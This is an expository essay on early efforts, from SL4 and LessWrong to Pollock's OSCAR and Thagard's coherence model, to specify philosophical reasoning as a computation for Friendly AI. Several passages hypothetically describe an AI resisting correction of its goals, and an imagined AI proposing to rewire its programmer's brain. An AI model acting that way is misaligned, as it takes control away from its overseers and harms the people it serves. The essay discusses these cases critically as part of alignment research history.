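# Early Attempts to Describe Philosophical Reasoning as Computation

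## Why AI designers wanted a definition of philosophy

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how it reaches right answers. Philosophers have long treated it as a question about their own field, but from about 2001 a small group of people on internet mailing lists and forums took it up for a practical reason. They were planning a very powerful artificial intelligence and had come to think it would need right answers to philosophical questions, but none of them knew how to write a program that would find any. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and one of the most persistent members of the group, asked in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) what the nature of philosophy is, how people practise it and "how should we program an AI to do it".

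An answer to the last part of his question would be a specification, meaning a description exact enough that a programmer could build the process without filling gaps with their own judgement. In looking for one, some members of the group tried to explain confused questions away with cognitive science, some wanted to replace academic philosophers' methods with those of science and AI research, and some described philosophy itself as a kind of computation. The question is still open. In a recent interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

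### From SL4 to LessWrong

The conversation started on SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a mailing list that Eliezer Yudkowsky set up for discussing superintelligent AI and other startling prospects. He believed that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and he wanted a place for the most shocking ideas. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message to 6 February 2000, while LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the list's start around 2001. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member recalls that SL4 split off from Extropians, an older transhumanist list, and that its members often discussed whether an AI with general, human-like abilities would be safe or dangerous by default.

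That dispute bears on philosophy because a superintelligence that became wise and good by itself would need no philosophical instructions. Yudkowsky once believed something close to this, but in a December 2004 SL4 message about the economic impact of AI, he wrote that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences (Yudkowsky, 2004). In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, Dai (2013) was a little more open to the possibility. He allowed that any superintelligence might naturally end up thinking philosophically, but saw no way to be confident of this in advance.

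Yudkowsky eventually went quiet on SL4 to work on AI safety directly, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to train other people first. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality. His posts there became the initial content of LessWrong, a community blog with voting and threaded comments, which opened in February 2009.

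Yudkowsky also founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The title of his early manuscript, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), uses the forums' name for what they wanted, a very powerful AI that its builders designed to act on good goals. Dai came from cryptography, and the bitcoin white paper cites his 1998 proposal for a digital currency, b-money. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he posted to SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and to LessWrong from 2009. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai (2010) told members of a list he had started that he now did most of his talking at LessWrong, partly because people there kept to fairly strict standards of clarity and logic. Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived later, argued on LessWrong in 2011 that the prospect of advanced AI had put a deadline on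 very old philosophical questions. He became the Singularity Institute's executive director that year.

### What the machine would take for granted

The people on these forums assumed that a very powerful AI would act on whatever answers about value, probability and decision its design contained, whether or not its designers had noticed giving them. Their usual model of an AI came from decision theory, and it shows which parts of a design contain these answers.

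An expected utility maximizer is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value under a fixed scoring of outcomes. The score of an outcome is its utility, U. To rate an action *a*, the agent takes every outcome *s* that might follow, multiplies its utility by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

Suppose one action is certain to lead to an outcome worth 50, and another has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 100 and otherwise yields nothing. The expected utilities are 50 and 60, so the agent chooses the second action. The calculation includes no step for checking whether the better outcome should be worth 100, because the designer already set that value in the utility function U.

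Bayesian updating is the rule such an agent uses to revise its probabilities when it gets new evidence. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. For example, suppose a bag holds ten coins, nine of them fair and one with heads on both sides. Somebody draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. Before the toss, the chance that it was the two-headed coin was 10 per cent. The overall probability of heads was 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the new probability is 0.1 ÷ 0.55, or about 18 per cent. Because the rule multiplies the old probability, a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero however many heads turn up.

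Updating therefore needs a starting point, and the universal prior is an attempt at one that would suit any subject. It assigns a starting probability to every computable hypothesis, meaning one whose predicted observations can be generated by some computer program. Shorter programs get more weight. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, or 1/1,024 for ten bits and roughly a millionth for twenty. Ray Solomonoff developed the idea in the 1960s as a formal version of the preference for simple explanations. The prior covers an enormous range of possible worlds, but it gives no weight to a hypothesis that no program can express, and Dai argued in 2010 that an agent with this prior could not realize that the prior was wrong.

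A maximizer's utility function contains a theory of value, its prior contains a theory of what there could be, and its rule for combining them is a theory of rational choice. People can sometimes argue each other out of a bad theory, but this is much harder with a maximizer because it rates any proposed change to its goals by its current goals, and a future in which it pursues something else will usually get a low score. One commenter on Dai's 2013 post saw this as an advantage, since an AI with enough power would protect the definition of its goal even before it had worked out what the definition implied. But it would protect a mistaken definition in the same way, and Dai feared an AI "stuck with making wrong or suboptimal decisions for eternity".

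He thought that such an AI needed nearly every major area of philosophy. It needs moral philosophy to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, and moral philosophy seems to depend on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics, among others. It also needs decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics. Even some questions that sound remote would affect what the AI does. *My answers to Wei Dai's questions* (2007), a reply on another mailing list, quotes some questions that Dai posted to SL4 in November 2007 and would like a superintelligence to answer. One concerns a deterministic program that simulates the firing of neurons in a state of pleasure. Is running it twice twice as good as running it once, or good at all? An AI with many computers has to act one way or the other, though a philosopher can leave the question open. If identical runs add up, the best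 use of the computers may be to repeat one pleasant moment endlessly. If they don't, every run after the first adds nothing of value.

Designers still have to make such choices when they leave the AI to work out its own goals. In Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, summarised in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI predicts what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and derives its utility function from the wishes that converge. Someone has to define knowing more and decide how much agreement counts as convergence.

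A commenter under Dai's 2013 post proposed a smaller goal, saying he would be happy with an AI that made people on Earth better off and left the rest of the universe for later. Dai asked how it would then prevent things like private simulations of hell. The commenter answered that the AI would need power over people for that, but not over the whole universe. Such an AI would control far less territory but still need nearly all the same philosophy, because to forbid bad uses of the universe it has to tell which uses are bad. In a LessWrong thread titled *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, one contributor instead questioned the researchers, doubting that even world-class ones would do more good than harm by trying to build a Friendly AI.

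Dai distinguished AI safety from Friendly AI. In 2013, he used "AI safety" to mean making sure that a particular AI does not cause a disaster, and its problems depend on what kind of AI people build. Friendly AI meant working out which AI to build so that as little as possible of the universe's potential value is wasted. The demand for a definition of philosophy comes from Friendly AI, the more ambitious project. Keeping one machine from doing damage may require much less.

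### Describing, advising and specifying

A description of philosophy can be true without being useful to a programmer. Readers of Dai's 2010 post offered several accounts of the subject. One commenter thought it was roughly the study of confusing questions, which stop being philosophy once they stop being confusing. Physics, for example, was once called "natural philosophy", and economics began as an offshoot of moral philosophy. Another liked the definition of philosophy as any academic study that has no other classification. These accounts may well be accurate, and they help explain why philosophy has a reputation for getting nowhere, since its successes are reclassified as other subjects. But they don't specify what a machine should do when given a confusing question.

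Advice on how to reason comes closer to a specification. Dai published a post called "Tips and Tricks for Answering Hard Questions" in January 2010, and philosophy teachers give similar advice, such as to look for a counterexample or define your terms. This advice helps students because they can already tell a counterexample from an irrelevance, an ability that a specification would have to spell out.

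Long division is an example of a task with a specification. To divide 952 by 7, you start with the 9, which 7 goes into once, with 2 left over. You bring down the 5 to make 25, which 7 goes into three times, with 4 left over. Then you bring down the 2 to make 42, which 7 goes into exactly six times, so the answer is 136. A child can follow these steps without knowing why they work, and so can a machine. Anyone can also check the answer by multiplying 136 by 7 to get 952, without trusting the person who did the division.

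Philosophers have no agreed counterpart to the procedure for division or to the check by multiplication. The reply to Dai's 2007 questions illustrates this. Its author tried to answer them within about a day, using a scheme of Platonic forms outside space and time, mental processes that try to match those forms, and human conventions, but he held back the theory that was supposed to complete the scheme. Many readers will find this unconvincing, but they have no calculation that would show it is wrong. A faster computer would help with dividing a million-digit number, where the steps are known, but not with a hard philosophical question, where nobody knows which steps would lead to an answer.

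Another option was to skip the method and give the AI finished philosophical answers. Dai (2013), in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, compared this with two ways of having an AI do philosophical work itself. He thought the record of past attempts made it very unlikely that a Friendly AI team would have complete and correct solutions to a diverse range of philosophical problems. In 2010 he had called working on metaphilosophy instead "slightly easier", or at least less explored, but said he was not optimistic about either.

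### Five tests for a specification

The people in this debate made different demands of a specification at different times, and none of them collected these demands in one list. The five tests below summarize them, and long division passes all five.

1. **A programmer can code it.** Dai's phrase in 2013 was that one would have to specify "doing philosophy" as an algorithm. An instruction such as "weigh the arguments" fails until somebody says how to weigh them.
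2. **It says which questions to answer and which to dismiss.** In arithmetic the rule is short: nobody may divide by zero. Philosophers disagree about which of their questions are deep and which rest on a muddle, and the difference has consequences. An AI that dismissed questions about consciousness might treat people very differently from one that took them seriously.
3. **It has a standard of correctness beyond the approval of the people it replaces.** If an answer is right whenever philosophers would endorse it, the machine inherits their mistakes. Dai ran into this difficulty in 2010. It seemed obvious to him that a mind unable to see a certain error was simply defective, and then he asked whether that intuition was correct and how anyone could tell.
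4. **It covers questions nobody foresaw.** Dai could name some problems in advance, such as how to reason about agents that can make copies of themselves, or what becomes of an AI's goals when it radically changes its picture of what the world consists of. He worried about the ones missing from his list, over a period running "from now until the end of the universe".
5. **People can test it before the system is powerful.** Dai objected to some designs because the AI would need superhuman power before it could solve any of its philosophical problems. That leaves no safe occasion for finding out whether it solves them well.

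Some of these demands are hard to meet together. A trial run on a weak system needs questions whose answers the examiners already know, so it reveals little about how the system would handle unforeseen questions. It also relies on the examiners' approval, which is not supposed to be the final standard. Long division avoids both difficulties because multiplication can check any answer, even to a problem nobody has done before.

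## Before 2007: reasoning programs and an AI that doubts its own goals

Some philosophers were turning parts of their subject into computer programs well before SL4 existed. Aaron Sloman (1978), a philosopher who later became a professor of artificial intelligence, thought that philosophers should test their theories by designing working systems. A philosopher with a theory of how people see or count would try to build a machine that sees or counts that way, and learn from where it fails. The abstract for the revised edition of his book, *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy* (2019), describes this work as constructing, testing and debugging computational models.

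One program in the book, POPEYE, interpreted pictures of overlapping letters. Any small piece of such a picture is ambiguous, but each piece helps to interpret the others, and most people see a familiar word. Sloman believed that philosophy and science share the job of explaining how things are possible. A program like POPEYE shows one way that seeing a word is possible, though not that people see words that way. The philosopher Stephen Stich criticised Sloman for counting explanations of possibilities as a core part of science even when nobody could falsify them. Anyone can at least check POPEYE's answer by looking at the picture, but there is no similar way to check answers about consciousness, free will and scepticism, the subjects of the book's last chapter.

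### Provisional reasons in OSCAR

John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, wrote a program for reasoning in general. In *OSCAR*, he starts from how little anyone knows. Someone who wants to adopt a kitten knows nothing about almost all the kittens in the world, but can still choose one. A reasoner in that position has to accept conclusions that its evidence makes probable but doesn't guarantee, and be ready to take them back. Philosophers call this defeasible reasoning.

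OSCAR builds arguments out of reasons, which link premises to conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which support them provisionally. For example, "This object looks red to me" is a prima facie reason to believe that the object is red. A defeater is a consideration that overturns a prima facie reason in one of two ways.

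A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. Suppose your colleague Claudio, who is usually right, tells you that the object isn't red. You now have a reason on each side and should go with the stronger one. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion, but not a reason to think the conclusion false. Suppose you learn that red lights are shining on the object. Red light can make a white object look red, so you can no longer judge this one's colour by how it looks, though it might still be red. If you trust Claudio more than your eyes, you end up believing that the object isn't red, whereas learning about the lights should leave you with no opinion. The red light example is older than the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* discusses it in connection with Roderick Chisholm, whose idea Pollock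 developed into his theory of reasons and defeaters.

To decide what to believe, OSCAR puts all its arguments into one network and marks each conclusion as defeated or undefeated. In simple cases it follows four rules:

1. A conclusion is undefeated if it is part of the starting information, such as what the agent perceives, or if at least one undefeated argument supports it. Otherwise it is defeated.
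2. An argument is undefeated only if every step in it is undefeated.
3. An argument is defeated if some undefeated argument supports a defeater for one of its steps.
4. An argument is undefeated if no undefeated argument supports a defeater for any of its steps.

In the red object example, OSCAR might start with the information that the object looks red and that the lamp is labelled "red bulb". From the label it infers that the light is red, and from this that looking red doesn't guarantee being red here. Nothing in the network attacks either step, so by rule 4 the argument is undefeated. This argument supports a defeater for the step from "looks red" to "is red", so by rule 3 OSCAR marks that step as defeated. No other argument supports "is red", so OSCAR drops that conclusion. It has no argument for any other colour, so it forms no belief about the object's colour.

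Now suppose a reliable electrician reports that somebody mixed up the labels. This undercuts the inference from the label to the conclusion that the light is red. OSCAR withdraws that conclusion, which was the only defeater for the original inference. It then concludes again that the object is red, although it has received no new information about the object.

The rules need a starting point, which some networks lack because they are circular. In Pollock's example, Jones enters a windowless room and says that it is raining, then Smith enters and says that it isn't. Both are reliable, and each report gives OSCAR a defeater for the other. The rules allow two sets of markings, one in which Jones's report stands and one in which Smith's does. Pollock's solution was to accept an argument only if it is undefeated in every set of markings that the rules allow, so OSCAR accepts neither report. Some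 arguments defeat themselves, so neither "defeated" nor "undefeated" fits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Pollock's System* gives a formal version of the rules that can leave such arguments unmarked.

The same method handles an old puzzle about lotteries. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, you have excellent reason to think any particular ticket will lose. But if you accept this conclusion for every ticket, you have to believe that no ticket will win, even though you know one will. OSCAR can mark the tickets in a million ways, each with a different winner. No ticket loses in all of them, so OSCAR never concludes that a particular ticket will lose, only that it is very unlikely to win.

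An extension of this puzzle led Pollock to change the program. Suppose you know about the lottery only from a newspaper. You could combine the million arguments that each ticket will lose, conclude that none will win, and decide that the newspaper's description of the lottery must be false. Pollock thought it obvious that you should believe the newspaper. His 1986 rules failed on this case, so he replaced them. Under the newer rules, some ticket wins in every allowed set of markings, so the argument against the newspaper always fails.

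He wrote that the final test of such rules is whether they give the right answer where "we have clear intuitions". He thought people already know how to reason, even if they can't say what they know, and that the epistemologist's job is to put that knowledge into words. This is a sensible way to choose rules for reasoning about lotteries and rain, where people agree. It helps less with the questions Dai wanted answered, because people's intuitions about them conflict and some may be wrong.

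OSCAR also depends on people for the reasons it works with. Users can add or remove its patterns of inference and even replace the method for deciding which conclusions stand. Somebody has to choose the reasons, give each one a strength, and list what would defeat it. Pollock found that undercutting defeaters were often the hardest part to get right, and he wasn't confident that OSCAR handled strengths correctly. The red light is an easy case because everyone knows it makes things look red. A philosopher who dismisses a moral intuition as an accident of evolution is also offering an undercutting defeater, but OSCAR can't assess it until somebody has worked out when evolution makes an intuition unreliable, and philosophers disagree about that.

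### Reasoning without a last step

In ordinary deduction, a proved conclusion stays proved, but OSCAR may withdraw a conclusion for two reasons. New information may count against it, as with the lamp, or OSCAR may find a new argument against it by reasoning further from the information it already has. Pollock had distinguished these two kinds of defeasibility in *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995), his book on how to build a person, and later called reasoning that allows for both "doubly defeasible".

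Pollock thought that an agent with human-level intelligence would need at least first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about "all" and "some". No general procedure can tell whether an argument for a given statement exists in this logic, so none can tell whether an argument for a defeater exists either. The search for defeaters therefore has no end, but an agent has to act at some point. OSCAR acts on whatever conclusions are undefeated so far and can revise them later.

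Pollock showed that with a fixed set of starting information, the status of each conclusion eventually settles. OSCAR might accept a claim at step 10, reject it at step 5,000 and never revise that judgment again, but nothing at step 5,000 would show that this was the last change. For a reasoner of this kind, Pollock wrote, "nothing is ever completely finished". A provisional answer is fine for choosing a kitten, but it is more worrying when an AI is about to do something that nobody can undo. From 2019, people on the forums considered whether philosophy might be a computation that revises its output without limit.

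Pollock thought that calculating expected utilities wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent never has all the probabilities it needs. He illustrated this with a table of 300 numbered blocks and a button for each one. You have 300 turns, and on each one you can press a button or do nothing. Each press costs two dollars and sends a robot arm to pick up the matching block. You win 100 dollars for every block it removes. Half of the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy one only a tenth of the time. Between presses, you can pay a dollar to look at the table and see which blocks are left.

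Most people quickly see that the best plan is to press every button once and never look. But a planner that wants a complete set of probabilities has to cover all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of blocks that might be on the table. That is about 10⁹⁰, more than the estimated number of particles in the universe. When Pollock last surveyed planning programs, none could even represent the problem. There may be cleverer ways to encode this puzzle, but it is hard to dispute his broader point that an agent has to reason its way to the few probabilities it needs, and therefore still has to rely on provisional conclusions.

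### Thagard's best split

Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, tried to program a different part of philosophy. Many philosophers test a moral principle against their judgements about particular cases, then adjust one or the other until everything fits together. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. "Fits together" is too vague to program, and in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1998) Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt defined it precisely.

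You start with a list of claims and divide them into those you accept and those you reject. Some pairs of claims are linked because they support each other, and others because they conflict. A split satisfies a supporting link if it accepts both claims or rejects both, and a conflicting link if it accepts one and rejects the other. Every link has a weight. A claim can also have its own weight, for instance because it reports something you have observed or a judgement you feel sure of, and this weight counts if you accept the claim. The most coherent split has the largest total weight of satisfied links and accepted claims.

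Take the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Consider three claims:

- P: you should save the most lives.
- J1: pushing the man is wrong.
- J2: diverting the trolley is permissible.

P and J2 support each other, with a weight of 2. P and J1 conflict, with a weight of 3, since pushing the man would save the most lives. J2 has a weight of 3 of its own, and J1 has a weight of 1. Three claims allow eight splits:

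| Claims accepted | Total if J1 has weight 1 | Total if J1 has weight 3 |
|---|---|---|
| P, J1 and J2 | 6 | 8 |
| P and J2 | **8** | 8 |
| P and J1 | 1 | 3 |
| J1 and J2 | 7 | **9** |
| P only | 3 | 3 |
| J1 only | 6 | 8 |
| J2 only | 3 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 2 |

With the original weights, the best split accepts P and J2. It scores 8: 2 for their mutual support, 3 for accepting P while rejecting J1, and 3 for J2 itself. Accepting both judgements and rejecting P scores only 7. The program would therefore accept that you should save the most lives and reject your belief that pushing the man is wrong.

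If you raise J1's own weight to 3, the score of the split that accepts both judgements rises to 9, the highest, so the program now rejects the principle. The two splits tie when J1's weight is exactly 2, so the verdict depends on whether the weight is above or below 2. The method has no step for finding the weight, so people have to supply it. Someone who thinks the reluctance to push is a bias will choose a low number, while someone who thinks it reflects a real moral difference will choose a high one. The program helps by showing them exactly where they disagree, but it can't determine who is right.

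The method also works only with the claims on the list. When the program accepts J1 and J2 and rejects P, no principle is left to explain why diverting is permissible and pushing is wrong. Philosophers have suggested one, that it is worse to use somebody's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Thinking of that principle was a large part of the philosophical work, and a program that sorts existing claims would never have produced it.

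A faster computer wouldn't help anyone choose the weights, but it would help with splitting long lists of claims. Each extra claim doubles the number of possible splits, so 30 claims have more than a billion. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best split is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. They described several ways to find a good split quickly, usually without a guarantee that it is the best.

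### Goals as guesses

OSCAR and Thagard's method both start from whatever judgements people type in. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could notice when such judgements were mistaken, including those that defined its goals. An AI that is certain of its goals would resist having them corrected, because it would judge any change by the goals it already has.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI uncertain about its goals. It would treat its present goals as hypotheses about what it ought to be doing, and its programmers' statements as evidence. He described an AI that considers 100,000 possible worlds and thinks that some action is friendly in 90,000 of them. The programmer wrongly objects to the action in only 9 of those 90,000. If the programmer would also object in 9,000 of the 10,000 worlds where the action is unfriendly, an objection leaves 9,009 possible worlds, and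 the action is friendly in only 9 of them. The AI's confidence that the action is friendly then falls from 90 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. An AI that reasons like this has no motive to silence its programmers, because doing so would deprive it of its best information.

This works only if the AI understands what the evidence is about. In one of Yudkowsky's imagined dialogues, a programmer tells the AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of them. When the programmer protests, the AI concludes that its real goal must be to satisfy him, so it proposes to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction. It has accepted the correction but is still about to cause a disaster. Yudkowsky thought the AI needed to know why the programmer's words mattered.

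### Treating a programmer's mistake as an error

His answer was to have the AI look for the causes behind what the programmer says. He called these causes "shapers". Suppose someone proposes that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count half as much. Most people would refuse because they believe in moral equality, and that belief comes from a more basic habit of wanting a reason to treat anyone differently. The belief and the habit are both shapers.

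An AI that understood shapers could repair a programmer's argument. If it found that a programmer had based a moral view on a sound principle and a false factual belief, it could keep the principle, correct the belief and work out what follows. When programmers felt sure of something but couldn't say why, they could mark it as an "anchor" so that the AI would look for the reasons itself.

"Causal validity semantics" was Yudkowsky's name for applying this to the entire AI, including its code. Suppose you mean to type "friendly" and a stray keystroke produces "frqendly". You recognise the q as an error and correct it, rather than conclude that you must have wanted it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat a bug in its program, a bit flipped by radiation or a badly designed goal in the same way. It would trace its goals back to the programmers' keystrokes, then to their intentions, and then to the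 philosophies that produced those intentions. Wherever something had gone wrong, it would rewrite itself as the programmers should have written it. If they came to regret causal validity semantics itself, they could tell the AI, and ideally it would give that up too.

The rule behind this is that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes". Yudkowsky saw that the rule leads to trouble if you trace the causes back far enough, and a section called "Story of a Blob" describes the early part of that history. A blob of chemicals floats in a primordial sea and does best at 80 degrees Fahrenheit. A chance mutation makes its membrane pulse, so it swims about at random, reaches fresh food more often than its neighbours, and has more descendants. Yudkowsky denied that this blob has a goal, since it would swim into a volcanic vent as readily as away from one. Then another mutation makes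 blobs turn away from water hotter than 83 degrees. Their movement now depends on their surroundings and tends towards cooler water from many starting points, so it is directed at a goal, even though nobody intended the mutation that caused it.

People descend from something like the blob, and they write the AI's goals. If an effect can't be more valid than its cause, and the early causes were random mutations, it seems that neither human values nor the AI's goals have any validity. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that took the rule this far would lose every reason for doing anything, including following the rule. He proposed that it should correct the errors it could identify, using all its principles together to judge each one. He called this renormalization and thought it was roughly what human philosophers already do. He wrote that an AI that could do it "has all the structure of a human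 philosopher". He called the conclusion very tentative and admitted that he was "still slightly shaky" on the problem of where validity begins.

The proposal works best for mistakes that the programmer would immediately admit, such as a typing error. It is much harder to apply to a programmer who sincerely believes that animal suffering doesn't matter. Their upbringing caused that belief, but it also caused most of their good beliefs, and the AI has to know which causes to trust. Yudkowsky gave it some guidance, for example that false beliefs and rationalization were bad causes and the wish to treat people alike was a good one.

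For the rest, Yudkowsky relied on what human beings have in common. He argued that if you combined everyone's preferences, the selfish ones would mostly cancel out because each favours a different person, while the altruistic ones would reinforce each other. He gave the example of two children with a candy bar, one who wants all of it and one who wants to share it equally. Giving the greedy child three-quarters would be a compromise, but it wouldn't be fair. If 95 per cent of humanity agrees that half each is fair, he thought, then it is. This approach frees the AI from its programmers' quirks, but the AI would still adopt any error that nearly everyone shares.

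The method would also have been difficult to test. Yudkowsky expected a young AI's guesses about philosophy to be useless, or right only by coincidence. He warned that they might still be useless when the AI first became able to improve itself very rapidly, which is when its makers would most need to know whether the method worked.

Twelve years later, a commenter on Dai's *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* wrote that causal validity semantics was the closest thing they had seen to an explicit algorithm for doing philosophy, then corrected themselves and credited the intuitions that had led Yudkowsky to the idea. They suggested that philosophical intuitions belong to a larger class of causes that can justify beliefs or values, and that it should be possible in theory to identify these causes formally. They recommended "Story of a Blob" and the sections on causal validity. One reader replied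 that they had found the text "largely impenetrable" when they first read it and still did, and asked for a translation into the forum's current language. Another said that it was "deprecated for a reason" and that they couldn't read it either. The idea may still be good, but a programmer would have needed such a translation to use it.

### Asking what people would conclude

By 2004 Yudkowsky himself had moved on to a new proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would still look for the intent behind people's words, but it would now work out what humanity as a whole would want after learning more and thinking for longer. He explained the basic idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is there, but you know it is in box B. In a clear sense Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend would give it to him.

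The AI would do something similar for everyone, considering both the facts they were missing and the kind of people they wanted to be. It would be more cautious where their wishes conflicted or where it couldn't predict them. The programmers wouldn't have to settle moral philosophy, because the AI would refer its questions to improved versions of the people affected. Even the method of prediction could be revised, because people might have wishes about that too.

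This requires much less of the designers than describing how a philosopher thinks. They could leave philosophy to the human minds that the AI models, without understanding how those minds do it, an approach that Dai later called black-box metaphilosophical AI. But they would still have to tell the AI which changes to a person count as improvements. This is easy when Fred is missing one fact, because anyone can open the boxes and find out what he would have chosen if he had known it. If Fred is confused about free will, there is no similar way to find out what he would think without the confusion. A model of Fred that thought about the question for a thousand years might reach the right answer, or it might only elaborate on his original mistake.

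## 2008: explaining the mind that asks the question

In early 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts on Overcoming Bias about confusions like Fred's. He thought some philosophical questions have no answer because they come from a quirk in how people think, and that you get rid of such a question by explaining in detail how the mind comes to ask it. He called this dissolving the question. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett had already used cognitive science in a similar way, but Yudkowsky tried to make it a method his readers could practise.

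### Two people and a falling tree

*How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, a February 2008 essay in the series, starts with an old question: if a tree falls in a forest and nobody hears it, does it make a sound? Yudkowsky had once watched two people argue about this in earnest. One thought the tree makes a sound like any other falling tree. The other asked how there could be a sound that no one hears.

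The usual verdict is that the two sides mean different things by "sound". One means vibrations in the air and the other means the experience of hearing. They agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears it. Yudkowsky agreed with this verdict, but he also wanted to know why people get into such arguments. Psychologists who study biases often learn more about thinking from people's mistakes than from their correct answers. He treated the argument as a mistake of this kind and asked what sort of mind would make it.

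His explanation uses two invented categories of objects, which you sort as they come off a factory conveyor belt. Most are either blue, furry, egg-shaped "bleggs" or red, smooth, cube-shaped "rubes". Bleggs contain vanadium and nearly all glow in the dark, while rubes contain palladium and don't glow.

About 2 per cent of the blue eggs contain palladium instead of vanadium. Whether to call one of these a blegg depends on why you want to know. If you are choosing a bin for it, it counts as a rube, because the factory wants the palladium. If you are predicting whether it will glow in the dark, it counts as a blegg, because these eggs glow as often as other blue eggs. In both cases, "Is it a blegg?" stands in for a more practical question. Once you know what the egg contains and whether it glows, you no longer need the category, yet you may still feel like asking whether it is really a blegg.

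### A network with a unit in the middle

To explain that feeling, Yudkowsky compared two simple neural networks that could sort the objects. *Neural Categories*, an earlier post in the series, describes how they work. Both networks have a unit for each of five features: colour, shape, texture, glow and metal. A unit takes a positive value for the blegg version of its feature and a negative value for the rube version.

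Network 1 connects every unit to every other, with ten connections in all. It learns by strengthening the connections between units that are often active together. Suppose you show it a furry, egg-shaped object in an odd reddish purple, without knowing whether the object glows or what is inside. Activity passes between the units until they settle, with strongly positive values for glowing and for vanadium. The network has predicted that the object glows and contains vanadium, although it has no unit for "blegg".

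Network 2 adds a central unit for the category, and the five feature units connect only to it. Activity flows from the features you have observed to the centre, then out to those you haven't. This takes five connections, compared with ten in Network 1. For 100 features, Network 1 would need 4,950 connections and Network 2 would need 100.

Network 2 is also faster, since it reaches its prediction in one step. Network 1 may take a long time to settle or never settle, and it can count the same evidence twice as activity circulates. Its one advantage is that it can easily store exceptions, such as that red objects never glow even when they resemble bleggs in most other ways. But neurons are slow, and an animal that sees something big, yellow and striped must quickly recognise it as a tiger, so Yudkowsky thought it a fair guess that the brain is closer to Network 2.

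Suppose you have observed all five features of an object. In Network 1, you have then checked the value of every unit. In Network 2, the central unit is left over because no observation corresponds to it. Yudkowsky suggested that if your brain works like Network 2, this leftover unit feels like an unanswered question, so you still wonder whether the object is a blegg even though you know everything about it.

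The word "sound" could cause the same trouble. Vibrations in the air and the experience of hearing usually occur together, so one category can cover both. When a tree falls in an empty forest, the air vibrates but no one hears it. People can agree on both facts and still feel that there is a further fact about whether the tree made a sound. Yudkowsky saw the dispute over whether Pluto is a planet in the same way, since astronomers already knew Pluto's orbit, shape and mass.

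It is hard to notice this happening in yourself. When you look at a green cup, you just see the cup, without thinking that your visual cortex has constructed a picture of it. In the same way, people arguing about the tree think they are arguing about the tree, and don't notice that a category in their heads has failed to settle. Yudkowsky thought this is why people cling to their intuitions. If you tell them an intuition comes from a quirk of their brains, you seem to be denying something they can plainly see.

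### Four features and no verdict

Putting numbers into Network 2 shows how a category stays undecided. With suitable units and connections, the network does the same calculation as Naive Bayes, a standard method that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence about an object's category. In *Dissolving the Question*, Yudkowsky recommended learning how Naive Bayes works as an even better way to understand the leftover feeling.

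Suppose that half of all objects are bleggs and half are rubes, and that you record each object's colour, shape, glow and metal. Each feature matches the object's category 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. So 90 per cent of bleggs and 10 per cent of rubes are blue.

The category is useful when you have only part of the evidence. If you know that an object is blue, the chance that it is a blegg is 90 per cent. The chance that it is egg-shaped is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. Without knowing the colour, you would put that chance at 50 per cent.

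Now take an object that is blue and egg-shaped but doesn't glow and contains palladium. A blegg has this combination of features with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.0081. For a rube, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, which is also 0.0081. The two categories were equally likely to begin with, so the chance that the object is a blegg is:

(0.5 × 0.0081) ÷ (0.5 × 0.0081 + 0.5 × 0.0081) = 0.5

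This is exactly what it was before you looked at the object. Most objects don't leave you in this position:

| Blegg features, out of four | Chance that the object is a blegg | Share of all objects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.98% | 32.8% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 50% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| 0 | 0.02% | 32.8% |

About 95 per cent of objects fit clearly into one category, which helps to explain why a brain might use such a category despite the trouble it causes. The rest have two features of each kind. When you meet one of these, you know which bin to put it in and that it will stay dark, and thinking more about its category won't help you predict anything else.

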